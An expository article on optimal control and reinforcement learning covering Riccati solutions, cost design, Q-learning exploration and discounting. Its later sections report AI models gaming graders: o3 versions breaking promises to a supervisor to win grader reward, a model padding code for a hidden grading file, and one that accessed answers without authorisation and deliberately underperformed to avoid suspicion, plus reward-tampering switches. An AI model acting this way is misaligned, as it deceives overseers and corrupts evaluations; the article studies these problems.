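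### When the cheapest policy lets the state run away

The proof relied on the cost including the state. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, drops that term and penalizes only control effort, $c=u^2$. Doing nothing is then optimal because it has zero cost, but the deviation grows by 20% at every step.

The Riccati equation for this cost is $p=1.44p/(1+p)$, with roots 0 and 0.44. The root 0 is the true optimal cost. The root 0.44 is the lowest cost any stable linear rule can achieve, and the rule $u=-0.37x$ achieves it. Value iteration stays at 0 if it starts there but converges to 0.44 from any positive guess. Adding a penalty of $\delta x^2$, however small, makes the optimal policy stable. As $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal cost approaches $0.44x^2$ rather than 0.

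Two standard conditions exclude such cases. A system is stabilisable if some linear feedback rule brings it to the target. If no such rule exists, as when the motor has come loose, the deviation grows whatever the controller does. The system and cost together are detectable if the whole state must fade to zero whenever the control and the penalised part of the state do. Any deviation that can grow unchecked must therefore affect the cost. When both conditions hold and the weight on effort is positive, the Riccati equation has exactly one solution that is never negative, and the policy derived from it is stable.

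Detectability alone doesn't guarantee that the optimal cost is a Lyapunov function. If the deviation halves on its own at each step and the cost penalizes only effort, doing nothing is optimal and the system is stable, but $J^*$ is zero everywhere and can't be used to prove stability. According to *Discrete-time algebraic Riccati equation (DARE)*, a set of course notes, the solution is positive away from the target under the stronger condition of observability, which requires every motion of the state to affect the cost, including those that die out on their own.

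### Many solutions, only one of them stable

In one dimension, −0.51 is easy to recognise as the wrong root. With more state variables, $p$ becomes a matrix $P$, the cost becomes $x^\top P x$, and there are many more wrong solutions. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) argues that a problem with $n$ state variables has at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, the number of ways to choose $n$ things from $2n$. That is 2 for one variable, 6 for two and 924 for six, and only one solution in each case stabilises the system.

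The count comes from a $2n\times 2n$ matrix built from the dynamics and the cost weights. Its eigenvalues come in pairs, which in discrete time are reciprocals, like the factors 0.41 and 2.46 above. One picks $n$ of the $2n$ eigenvectors, places them side by side as columns, and calls the top half of this block $P_1$ and the bottom half $P_2$. If $P_1$ is invertible, $P=P_2P_1^{-1}$ solves the Riccati equation. The corresponding eigenvalues are the factors by which the controlled system grows or shrinks, so the system settles only if all $n$ of them are smaller than 1 in magnitude. *Iterative and doubling algorithms for Riccati-type matrix equations* (2020) adds that the stabilising solution is also the largest, just as 1.95 is larger than −0.51.

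$\binom{2n}{n}$ is probably too high for typical systems. A quadratic cost needs a symmetric $P$, and Ammar, Benner and Mehrmann give the extra condition that the chosen eigenvectors must meet to produce a symmetric $P$. For example, two unconnected one-dimensional systems with different dynamics have two roots each, so there are four quadratic solutions rather than the six given by the formula. Six such systems have 64 rather than 924. The number still grows exponentially, and only one solution stabilises all the systems. There may also be solutions that aren't quadratic. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) described the full set of solutions as an open question even for linear-quadratic problems.

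You and colleagues then tested whether a learner would converge to a wrong solution. For a two-dimensional problem in continuous time, they trained a neural network on 10,000 sampled states to minimise the squared Bellman residual, the difference between the two sides of the equation. The mean squared residual fell below $10^{-4}$, so training had succeeded by that measure. But the network had learned the unstable solution, plus a constant, and its controller drove the state away from the target. The result depended on the network's initial weights. Two common initialisation methods, which start with small weights, tended to produce the wrong solution.

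The one-dimensional example suggests why. Value iteration moves away from −0.51, but the squared residual is zero at both roots, so gradient descent can end at either. The dividing line is at $p=0.2$. Gradient descent ends at −0.51 from any start between −0.51 and 0.2, including 0, from which value iteration reaches the right answer. The danger is therefore greatest for learners that minimise the residual directly.

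Fixing some of the values in advance doesn't necessarily help. In the same two-dimensional problem, the right solution equals $1+\sqrt2$ everywhere on the unit circle. The unstable solution equals $1-\sqrt2$ there, so adding $2\sqrt2$ to it gives the same boundary value. Without discounting, adding a constant to a solution gives another solution with the same controller, because the controller depends only on differences in value.

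You and colleagues instead use the Lyapunov property to rule out the wrong answers. Their network computes

$$\hat V(x) = h(x)^\top h(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert x - x_{\text{target}}\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the output of layers that map the target to zero and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Whatever the weights, $\hat V$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If such a function solves the undiscounted Bellman equation, it is a Lyapunov function and its controller is stable.

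They compared this design with an ordinary network on two simulated nonlinear tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a two-dimensional drone to a hover, with five random seeds each. Both designs reached a small residual, but only the positive-definite network consistently learned a stable controller. It also beat an earlier method that gradually changes the discounting during training, with a trajectory cost of 6.98 against 10.28 on the cart and 8.64 against 362.31 on the drone. The design suits tasks with a resting point. For a walking robot, which has to settle into a repeating cycle instead, the researchers recommend better initial weights or methods that optimise the policy directly.

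A trained network solves the equation only approximately, so some methods check stability separately. In *Learning-Based Stable Optimal Control for Infinite-Time Nonlinear Regulation Problems* (2025), the value function is positive by construction, and training also requires it to fall along the system's path. *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints* (2026) proposes a constraint based on a Lyapunov function that need not be related to the optimal cost. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) instead uses the remaining residual to calculate how far off the learned values could be. A small residual is not enough by itself, because these bounds apply only to learned functions that are already positive around the target.

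### The weights as tuning knobs

The cost $x^2+u^2$ treats one unit of squared deviation as exactly as bad as one unit of squared effort. Hardly any engineer believes that about a real machine. Jouini and Rantzer (2021), in *On cost design in applications of optimal control*, describe the traditional view of the cost as "a set of tuning knobs" for trading effort against speed. With the cost $x^2+\rho u^2$, the knob is $\rho$:

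| Weight on effort $\rho$ | Control | Next state | Steps to shrink to 1% | First push from $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $-1.10x$ | $0.10x$ | 2 | 11.0 |
| 1 | $-0.79x$ | $0.41x$ | 6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | $-0.49x$ | $0.71x$ | 14 | 4.9 |
| 100 | $-0.38x$ | $0.82x$ | 23 | 3.8 |

An engineer whose motor can't push harder than 5 would raise $\rho$ to about 10, look at the response, and perhaps adjust $\rho$ again. The engineer settles on the final value because it works with this motor, not because anyone considers effort ten times as bad as deviation.

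Writing down a cost gives the engineer fewer numbers to choose and makes dangerous choices less likely. A linear feedback rule for a machine with 12 state variables and 4 motors contains 48 numbers, and many combinations would make the machine unstable. A cost with one weight per state variable and one per motor has 16, and if the system is stabilisable, any positive weights give a controller that is stable in the model.

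An engineer can also start with the controller and work back to a cost. Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, puts stability first and optimality second, and points out that under suitable conditions a stable feedback rule is optimal for some cost. Finding out which rules qualify is Kalman's inverse problem. Jouini and Rantzer use this idea to design controllers for nonlinear systems, where the simplest-looking cost can lead to an equation that is very hard to solve. They choose the Lyapunov function first and then calculate a cost for which it is the optimal value.

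One of their examples, reduced to a single angle, has the dynamics $\dot x = -\sin x + u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$. They choose $V(x)=1-\cos x$, which is zero at the target and positive nearby. For any positive effort weight $R$, this $V$ is the optimal cost if the running cost is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{4R}\right)\sin^2 x + R u^2,$$

and the optimal control is $u=-\sin x/(2R)$. Nobody had to solve a differential equation. But no customer asked for a penalty on $\sin^2 x$ either, or for one that drops from 1.25 to 1.06 when $R$ goes from 1 to 4. Jouini and Rantzer chose the penalty because it makes the answer easy to calculate.

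The quadratic cost has a similar origin. Engel and Babuška, in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, note that LQR uses it mainly because it gives linear systems an exact solution, a reason that no longer applies when a learner finds the solution numerically. In 2014 they tried it as a reward, negated and discounted, for a simulated robot arm that had to lift a weight to a horizontal position. The arm got close quickly but stopped short, with an average error of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees. Squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones, so the first ten or so time steps accounted for over 90% of the total cost, and the learner had little to gain from removing the last few degrees. Discounting made this worse. With absolute values instead of squares, the average error fell to 0.05 radians.

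### The case for a cost in physical units

The "truecost" proposed by Georgiev, LaValle and colleagues would rule out this kind of tuning, because physics or money would fix the numbers. They would also accept a reward if it were as concrete as profit. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, which they contrast with engineering practice. But an LQR weight of 10 on effort is no more physical than a reward of 7, and if Jouini and Rantzer describe the tradition correctly, control engineers have been adjusting their objectives all along.

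The total of a true cost has the advantage of measuring a real quantity. If the objective is energy in joules, a controller that scores 10% lower uses 10% less energy, and two teams can compare results. The total of 195 in the regulator example can't be meaningfully compared with the total from a design that used different weights.

However, the quantity that costs money may not include the goal. If $u^2$ is the energy the motor uses, minimising it alone gives the policy that does nothing while the deviation grows without limit. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this in planning problems by specifying the goal separately, so that costs stop only when the robot reaches a goal state and terminates. The equivalent here is to minimise energy among the rules that bring the deviation to zero, which gives $u=-0.37x$ and a cost of $0.44x^2$. The tuned controllers in the table approach the same rule as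 $\rho$ increases. The $x^2$ term in an LQR cost therefore both makes the controller bring the deviation to zero and sets how fast it does so.

### Some costs are harder to compute with

A stronger argument for tuning is that two costs with the same target can differ greatly in how much computation it takes to find a good controller. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2022) studies costs of the form $\lVert y\rVert^2+\epsilon\lVert u\rVert^2$. The designer chooses which outputs $y$ to penalise and how small to make the effort weight $\epsilon$. The main theorems concern receding horizon control, in which the controller plans a fixed time ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. A longer horizon requires more computation.

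The results depend on what the rest of the system does while the controller holds the penalised outputs at zero. If the rest settles by itself, engineers call the system minimum-phase. In that case, under the paper's technical assumptions, any planning horizon is long enough if $\epsilon$ is sufficiently small, and a single round of value iteration can be enough too. If the rest runs away, the system is non-minimum-phase, and the necessary horizon grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks. One of their examples is

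$$\dot\xi = -2\xi+\eta+u, \qquad \dot\eta = -10\xi+\eta, \qquad y=\xi.$$

This system returns to rest when $u=0$, but a controller that plans only a short way ahead and penalises effort lightly will destabilise it. The controller forces $\xi$ to zero, which leaves $\dot\eta=\eta$, and $\eta$ then grows exponentially.

Westenbroek and colleagues found a similar difference when they used soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to stabilise a simulated upright arm connected to its motor by a flexible, frictionless joint. When the cost penalised the arm's angle, the algorithm quickly learned to stabilise the arm for small values of $\epsilon$ but had difficulty with large ones. When the cost penalised the motor's angle, it had difficulty at every value they tried, even after 300,000 samples. Both angles are zero when the arm stands upright at rest, so a designer who cares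 only about reaching that position would have no reason to prefer one cost to the other except that it makes the computation easier.

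## What changes when the objective arrives as a reward signal?

A control engineer can use the cost function in calculations before the machine moves, and can even choose one that makes those calculations easier. A reinforcement learner starts without a formula for its reward. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. It must use this experience to work out what its actions do and how much reward they lead to.

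Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the environment by a single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. The learner observes only individual draws from this distribution.

### What the protocol assumes

The agent receives a reward at every step, but the reward may be zero at nearly all of them. A robot learning to walk can receive a reward proportional to its forward motion. A chess program usually receives 0 until the game ends and then 1, 0 or −1. If it loses after 60 moves, it has only that −1 to learn from, with no indication of which move was the mistake.

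The theory also assumes that each reward is an unbiased sample of a fixed function. Suppose that when the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, it finds two cans four times out of five and receives a reward of 2. Otherwise the battery dies and it receives −3. No single search produces a reward of 1, but averaging over many searches brings the learner close to the true mean of $(4\times2-3)/5=1$. Averaging wouldn't correct for a sensor that counts every can twice, and old averages become misleading if the person giving the rewards changes their mind.

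Finally, the agent must be able to influence its rewards only by acting in the task, not by changing the rule that produces them.

### Q-learning in the corridor

A table of $J^*$, the lowest total cost from each cell, is of little use to a robot without a map, because the robot doesn't know which cell an action leads to. Q-learning therefore keeps one entry for each pair of a cell and an action. $Q(x,u)$ estimates the total cost of taking action $u$ in cell $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the robot updates one entry:

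$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,Q(x,u) + \rho\left[\,c(x,u) + \min_{u'} Q(x',u')\,\right].$$

After the robot incurs the cost $c(x,u)$ and lands in $x'$, it adds that cost to the smaller of the two entries for $x'$. It then moves the old entry for $(x,u)$ a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the sum, where $\rho$ is the learning rate. Georgiev and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1 when no chance is involved, so the sum replaces the old entry.

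Suppose the corridor robot starts with a table of zeros, always takes the action with the lower entry, and goes left in a tie. It bumps into the wall and sets $Q(0,\text{left})$ to $1+0=1$. "Right" now has the lower entry, so it goes right. Continuing like this, it reaches cell 5 on its 15th move. On its second trip it walks straight there in five. The entries for moving right are then:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
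|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After the second trip | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Correct value | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Correct values spread backwards from the goal. After the first trip, the robot has the correct value for cell 4, which is 5, because there is no further cost once it reaches the goal. On the second trip, it adds that 5 to the cost of leaving cell 3 and gets 9, which is also correct.

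Value iteration does the same arithmetic for every cell and action. Each sweep computes all the sums $c(x,u)+J(x')$ and keeps the smaller one for each cell. Q-learning computes one of these sums per move, for the robot's current cell, and observes $x'$ instead of calculating it. Georgiev and colleagues treat each pair of a cell and an action as a state in a larger problem, where Q-learning with $\rho=1$ is exactly value iteration that updates one state at a time. In deterministic problems, this method is known to reach the correct values after finitely many updates, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every cell.

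When outcomes depend on chance, a learning rate of 1 would make each table entry reflect only its last trial, so the can-collecting robot's estimate of its immediate reward would jump between 2 and −3. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th trial makes the estimate exactly the average of the trials so far.

### The price of not knowing the model

A robot without a map can either explore until it has one and then plan, or use Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* gives the control engineer's names for these two approaches. An indirect method first identifies a model and then derives the control rule from it, while a direct method, such as Q-learning, finds the rule without a model.

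Georgiev and colleagues compared the two on a set of grid mazes in which every move had the same cost. Neither kind of algorithm had a map at the start. The indirect ones walked through the maze until they had seen every move, then ran value iteration or Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for finding shortest paths. Q-learning had up to 1,000 episodes of up to 3,000 steps each. With probability $\epsilon$ it took an exploratory action and otherwise the one that looked best, a rule known as $\epsilon$-greedy. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times. These are the results for one representative maze, Problem 10:

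| Method | Run time (exploring, then Dijkstra = 1) | Runs in which every value was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, $\epsilon=0$ (greedy) | 135 | 0% |
| Q-learning, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 260 | 0% |
| Q-learning, $\epsilon=0.75$ | 438 | 76% |
| Q-learning, $\epsilon=0.9$ | 250 | 100% |
| Q-learning, $\epsilon=1$ (random) | 760 | 100% |
| Exploring, then value iteration | 23 | Not reported |

Exploring first and then running Dijkstra's algorithm was about 135 times faster than greedy Q-learning and used about 23 times fewer actions. For a real robot, the number of actions probably matters more, since each one takes time and wears out the machine.

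The factor of 135 somewhat overstates the gap for anyone who only wants a path. Greedy Q-learning ran until it hit its limit because it never got the whole table right, but it had the correct value for the starting cell about halfway through. That still took about 69 times as long as the indirect method needed for the whole table. For anyone who wants every value, the fair comparison is with Q-learning at $\epsilon=0.9$. The indirect method was 250 times faster than that and used 46 times fewer actions.

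These mazes suit the indirect method because one trial of each move reveals the whole map. If moves had random outcomes, the robot would have to estimate their probabilities from repeated trials. Georgiev and colleagues gave the planner the exact probabilities, so their comparison leaves out the work of estimating them. In Problem 10, with moves going wrong one time in a thousand, the fastest Q-learner that got every value right took about three times as long as the faster version of value iteration. When moves went wrong one time in a hundred, no Q-learning setting they tried on that maze got every value right, though several found the correct value for the start.

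A direct method is more attractive when a model is hard to get. The summary of direct adaptive control gives the example of a two-legged robot. Its designer may be unable to specify how the limbs should move, but can easily specify that the robot should move forward without falling.

### Starting values decide what the learner tries

The greedy robot in the corridor explored without any random moves because the zeros in its table were optimistic cost estimates. Every real total cost is above zero, so each action looked worse than the untried ones once the robot had tried it.

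Positive rewards have the opposite effect. Suppose that every move earns 1, that entering cell 5 earns 20 and ends the task, and that $\gamma=0.9$. Avoiding the goal forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, while walking to it is worth about 16.6. A greedy learner with $\rho=1$ that happens to bump into the wall first updates that entry to 1 plus 0.9 times the best entry for cell 0:

| Starting value of every entry | Entry for "left" after one bump | Next move |
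|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Left again |
| 10 | 10 | A tie |
| 12 | 11.8 | Right |

In the first row, the entry for "left" climbs towards 10 while the entry for "right" stays at 0, so the robot bumps into the wall forever. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, derive the general rule. If each ordinary step earns $r$ and every entry starts at $Q_0$, the first update changes an entry by

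$$\rho\,(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{r}{1-\gamma} - Q_0\right).$$

The learner explores systematically if its starting values are above $r/(1-\gamma)$ and keeps returning to states it has already visited if they are below it. If they are exactly equal to it, the learner's early behaviour is random.

Changing the sign doesn't matter here either, because a table of zeros stays the same. A learner that starts from that table and maximises rewards of −1, −2 and so on makes the same moves as one that minimises costs of 1, 2 and so on. But people who work with rewards often prefer positive numbers, or a single reward at the goal, and a table of zeros is then pessimistic or neutral.

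A single prize at the goal leaves every entry at zero until the learner first finds it. Until then, as *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) points out, an $\epsilon$-greedy learner acts at random. A random walk takes 30 moves on average to get through the corridor, compared with 15 for the cost learner that breaks every tie the wrong way. If the goal were in cell 50, the figures would be 2,550 and 150. The random walk takes much longer when mistakes undo more progress. If every move left sent the robot back to cell 0, it would need 62 moves on average to reach cell 5 and about two quadrillion to reach cell 50.

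Earlier researchers had concluded from cases like this that an uninformed learner needs exponential time to find a goal, even when nothing is random. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that a small change, either penalizing every action or changing the starting values, makes the problem tractable.

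These two remedies are closely related. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that adding a constant $b$ to every reward is equivalent to lowering every starting value by $b/(1-\gamma)$. To see why, take two learners with the same experience. One receives $r$ and has the table $Q$. The other receives $r+b$, and each of its entries is higher by $b/(1-\gamma)$. The second learner's next target is

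$$r + b + \gamma\left(\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\right) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{b}{1-\gamma},$$

so the gap between the tables never changes, and both learners always prefer the same actions. (If the task can end, the constant must also apply after the end.) A negative shift therefore encourages exploration. A positive shift makes the learner cautious about actions it hasn't seen, which is useful when it has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't test its guesses.

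An agent wastes time if its starting values are too optimistic. Matignon and colleagues tried several starting values on a simulated mouse in a 20-by-20 maze with a reward of 1 at the cheese. With values above zero, the mouse reached the cheese sooner in the first trials, but it then kept exploring and took longer routes. They report no results for values below zero because the mouse took too long to reach the cheese. *ReversedQ* (2026) modifies an algorithm whose starting values were twice the largest possible return, and reports that halving them made a big difference.

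Even perfect reward shaping can fail if the learner's initial estimates of action values are too low. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards shaped so that the best action in each state earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less. If the estimates start slightly below 0, the best action stands out as soon as the learner tries it. If they start far below 0, a bad action can also look like an improvement, and a greedy learner will keep choosing it.

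### Reward as the size of an update

Policy-gradient methods, which people use to train many neural networks, need no table of values. The network outputs a probability for each action. The algorithm samples an action, observes the return $R$, and changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The return determines how far to go in that direction, and a negative factor reverses it. The number $b$ is a baseline, often an estimate of the average return, and the designer can choose it freely as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled action. It has no effect on the expected update, because

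$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

But a baseline can have a large effect on individual updates. Suppose that action A earns 11 and action B earns 10, and that the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A. At even odds, the gradient is $+\tfrac12$ for A and $-\tfrac12$ for B. Leaving out the step size, the updates are:

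| Baseline | After A | After B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, trying B and receiving a reward of 10 makes B more likely, even though it is the worse action. With a baseline of 10.5, the same reward makes B less likely. In this kind of learning, a reward is a weight on an update, and whether it makes an action more or less likely depends on what the algorithm subtracts from it.

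### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the standard textbook's view that a learning agent constantly tries to get more reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this view confuses what the training algorithm does with what the trained agent aims for. In a later note, Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods.

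Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no particular reason to want to press it, because training never strengthened thoughts about the button. Turner expects such a robot to care mainly about trash, and perhaps weakly about reward.

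Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily make reward the agent's aim, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't aim for it. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy don't show that an agent will aim for reward either, since they require the learner to try everything. A learner may not pursue a reward it has never experienced, just as a person who has never tried cocaine doesn't travel across the world to get it, however rewarding it would be.

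Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first policy. He thought that incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion coincided perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the two may coincide in the first examples. An agent that comes to value the task at that stage, and is clever enough to see how further training would change it, might avoid situations where reward and task completion differ. Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration may lead an agent to learn goals other than reward before training converges, even if the agent doesn't deliberately avoid anything.

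The choice of algorithm matters too. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This is clearly true of a program that predicts the total reward of each of several plans and carries out the plan with the highest.

Recent experiments give Christiano's view some support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the program that scores the model's outputs) rewards completing the task, and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty,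 and the leadership prefers completing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it.

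This is strong evidence against the expectation that reward stays a weak motive, at least for language models. In his essay, Turner had left open whether the expectation applies to these models, noting that training on text beforehand changes what reinforcement learning starts from. A language model has read about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them. The experiment doesn't show that o3 values reward for its own sake because, as Højmark and colleagues explain, their measure would give the same result for a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal.

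### A signal that can be tampered with

Sutton and Barto treat the reward as external to the agent even when a robot or an animal presumably computes it inside its own body. In a real machine, somebody has to keep the agent from changing the reward. The reward might come from a meter in the environment, software on the robot's own computer, or a grading program that the designer runs elsewhere, and the agent's actions may be able to affect any of these.

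Suppose the corridor robot gets its rewards from an energy meter, and cell 0 has a switch that makes the meter show +1 at every step from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, pressing the switch is worth about 10, while the direct walk is worth −11.4. A Q-learner that tries the switch will learn to use it, which is optimal under the Bellman equation for the signal it receives. The methods that make learning reliable also make the robot more likely to discover the switch, because a Q-table with optimistic initial values drives it to try every action.

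A planner that works from the formula $c(x,u)=x+1$ gains nothing from the switch, because the meter doesn't appear in the formula. The planner still depends on its sensors, so if the position reading gets stuck at 5, the robot will stop wherever it is.

Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. Turner expects that the agent will then decline to press it, because doing so would train the agent to care about the button instead of the trash. Quintin Pope, another researcher, remarked that such an agent would probably still want to control the button, to stop anyone else from changing the agent's values.

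A language model's grader is often a program that runs near the model's own work. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that found a hidden grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. In another case, taken from an Anthropic report, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, since a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither model changed how its reward was calculated. Moving the grader to a separate machine would prevent a model from rewriting it, but a model that has identified the grader's checks can still tailor its output to them. If the grader is itself a learned model, it can also make mistakes that the model being graded can exploit.

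## Can discounting change which behaviour is best?

An objective depends on how rewards are added up over time as well as on the rewards themselves. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which makes the computation easier but can change which policy is best. The best discounted policy may never reach a goal that is only five steps away, or may fail to stabilise a system that a simple controller could stabilise. In most standard problems, these failures disappear once the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the problem.

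### Why reinforcement learning discounts

Discounting keeps the totals of endless tasks finite, and it also gives the Bellman equation exactly one solution. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most $d$ in any state. After one round of value iteration they differ by at most $\gamma d$, because both updates use the same rewards and multiply the next state's value by $\gamma$. An operation that shrinks differences like this is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, which is why a discount removed the wrong solutions in the two-state example, and repeating it approaches that point from any starting guess. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes at most 44 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

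Discounting also reduces the noise in returns. If every reward has independent noise with variance 1, an undiscounted return over 1,000 steps has a variance of 1,000. A discounted return has a variance of at most $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about 5 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma=0.99$. Grand-Clément and Petrik note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) that many applications use $\gamma$ only as an artificial parameter, to control this kind of variance or to make an algorithm converge.

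Discounting is less useful to control engineers, because a good controller's total cost is already finite if the target incurs no cost. It also has a greater drawback for them, because a discounted total no longer measures a physical quantity. At $\gamma=0.9$, a joule used 22 steps from now counts as about a tenth of a joule. Georgiev and colleagues accept that discounting might suit unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but for robots they call it a "large and dangerous deviation from truecost".

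### The corridor robot that never arrives

Their example is the corridor, where walking from cell 0 to the goal costs 15 and staying in cell 0 costs 1 per step forever. With discounting, the two totals are

$$\text{walk: } 1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+4\gamma^3+5\gamma^4, \qquad \text{stay: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

| $\gamma$ | Walk | Stay | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 10 | Stay |
| 0.95 | 13.1 | 20 | Walk |
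| 1 | 15 | Infinite | Walk |

Setting the two totals equal and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3=5\gamma^4$, so the optimal behaviour changes at about $\gamma=0.916$. Below that value, it is optimal for the robot to bump into the wall forever.

At $\gamma=0.9$, whether the robot finishes the task depends on where it starts. From cell 2, walking to the goal costs 10.65 and turning back costs 12.9, so the robot walks to the goal. From cell 1, walking to the goal costs 11.6 and turning back costs 11, so it goes home and stays there.

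Longer tasks need a $\gamma$ closer to 1. If the goal were in cell 50, the walk would cost 1,275 before discounting, and it would be optimal only for $\gamma$ above about 0.9992. Even $\gamma=0.999$ would be too low, since staying would cost 1,000 and walking about 1,234. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a map has a route to the goal and a loop that avoids it, some choice of positive step costs and $\gamma$ makes looping optimal.

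In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) suggest changing the value of the terminal state instead of raising $\gamma$, because a $\gamma$ near 1 can make training slow and unstable. In the corridor at $\gamma=0.9$, a bonus on arrival is five steps away, so it is discounted to $0.9^5=0.59$ of its size. It has to be above 2.42 to make up the difference of 1.43 and get the robot to the goal. To choose the bonus, the designer has to know roughly how far away the goal is.

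### How close to 1 is close enough?

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that any MDP with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. Any policy that is optimal for one $\gamma$ above this threshold is optimal for every such $\gamma$ and also has the best long-run average reward.

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, so the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless the difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of $\gamma$. Because there are finitely many policies and states, no ranking changes once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

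Before that point, raising $\gamma$ can lead to a worse choice of action. In one of their examples, action A earns 1 immediately, while action B earns 0, then 6, then −8. Action B is worth $6\gamma-8\gamma^2$, which is more than 1 only when $\gamma$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore changes the best action from A to B, even though B's undiscounted total is −2. With enough states, the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as $\gamma$ rises.

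The threshold is hard to find without solving the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough. For the corridor it gives about $1-4\times10^{-68}$, while the actual threshold is 0.916. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) works on tightening such bounds and extends them to two-player games, where it is enough to bound the thresholds of the MDPs that arise when one player's policy is fixed.

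Yin and colleagues argue that in a problem with loops, no $\gamma$ below 1 may be high enough. However, one reward in their example equals $\gamma$, so changing the discount also changes the problem. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the bad loop stops being optimal once $\gamma$ reaches about 0.966, as the theorem requires. Their practical complaint is more convincing, since a threshold is little use to a learner that can't train reliably above it.

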